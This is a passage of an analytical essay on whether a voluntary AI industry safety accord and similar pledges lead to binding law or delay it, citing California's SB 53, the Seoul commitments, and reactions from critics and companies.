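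Trump's argument is weaker than Londoño's. Complexity is a reason to hire experts, and government institutes in Britain and the United States already test frontier models. The accord also depends on an outside auditor being able to understand a company's controls.

Pledges can also serve as drafts for later law. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a start", and its text says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Safety frameworks have already gone from a voluntary promise in Seoul in 2024 to a legal duty for large developers in California in 2026. Legislators could see what a framework looked like before they required one, and companies that had already written one had less reason to object.

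However, a law based on a pledge may copy its weaknesses. SB 53 lets each company choose its own thresholds, as the Seoul commitments did. This fits Ochigame's argument that the industry can tolerate mild rules that call for technical adjustments. If a law builds on pledges that companies wrote, legislators may start from terms the companies find comfortable.

Critics such as Alex Pascal, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, think pledges are no substitute for law. Pascal told NPR that "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers were the only ways to reduce the harm from AI. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Metzinger had already accused companies in 2019 of using ethics debates to delay regulation.

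Whether a pledge delays a law depends on what legislators would have done without it. In the United States, Trump opposed new federal rules before the accord and Congress was already deadlocked, so the accord probably did not prevent a law that autumn. It could do more to delay one in 2027, when the new Democratic-led Congress takes up AI safety, if opponents of a bill argue that the companies have already agreed to audits. Britain may be a better example of delay. According to Business Quarter, Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September.

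The accord has not ended calls for legislation, even from the industry. In a December letter, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates asked Congress for a separate AI regulator and mandatory safety disclosures. LaCasse reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had published their views on regulation days earlier. A careful company has a selfish reason to want a law, because a law can also apply to its less careful rivals.
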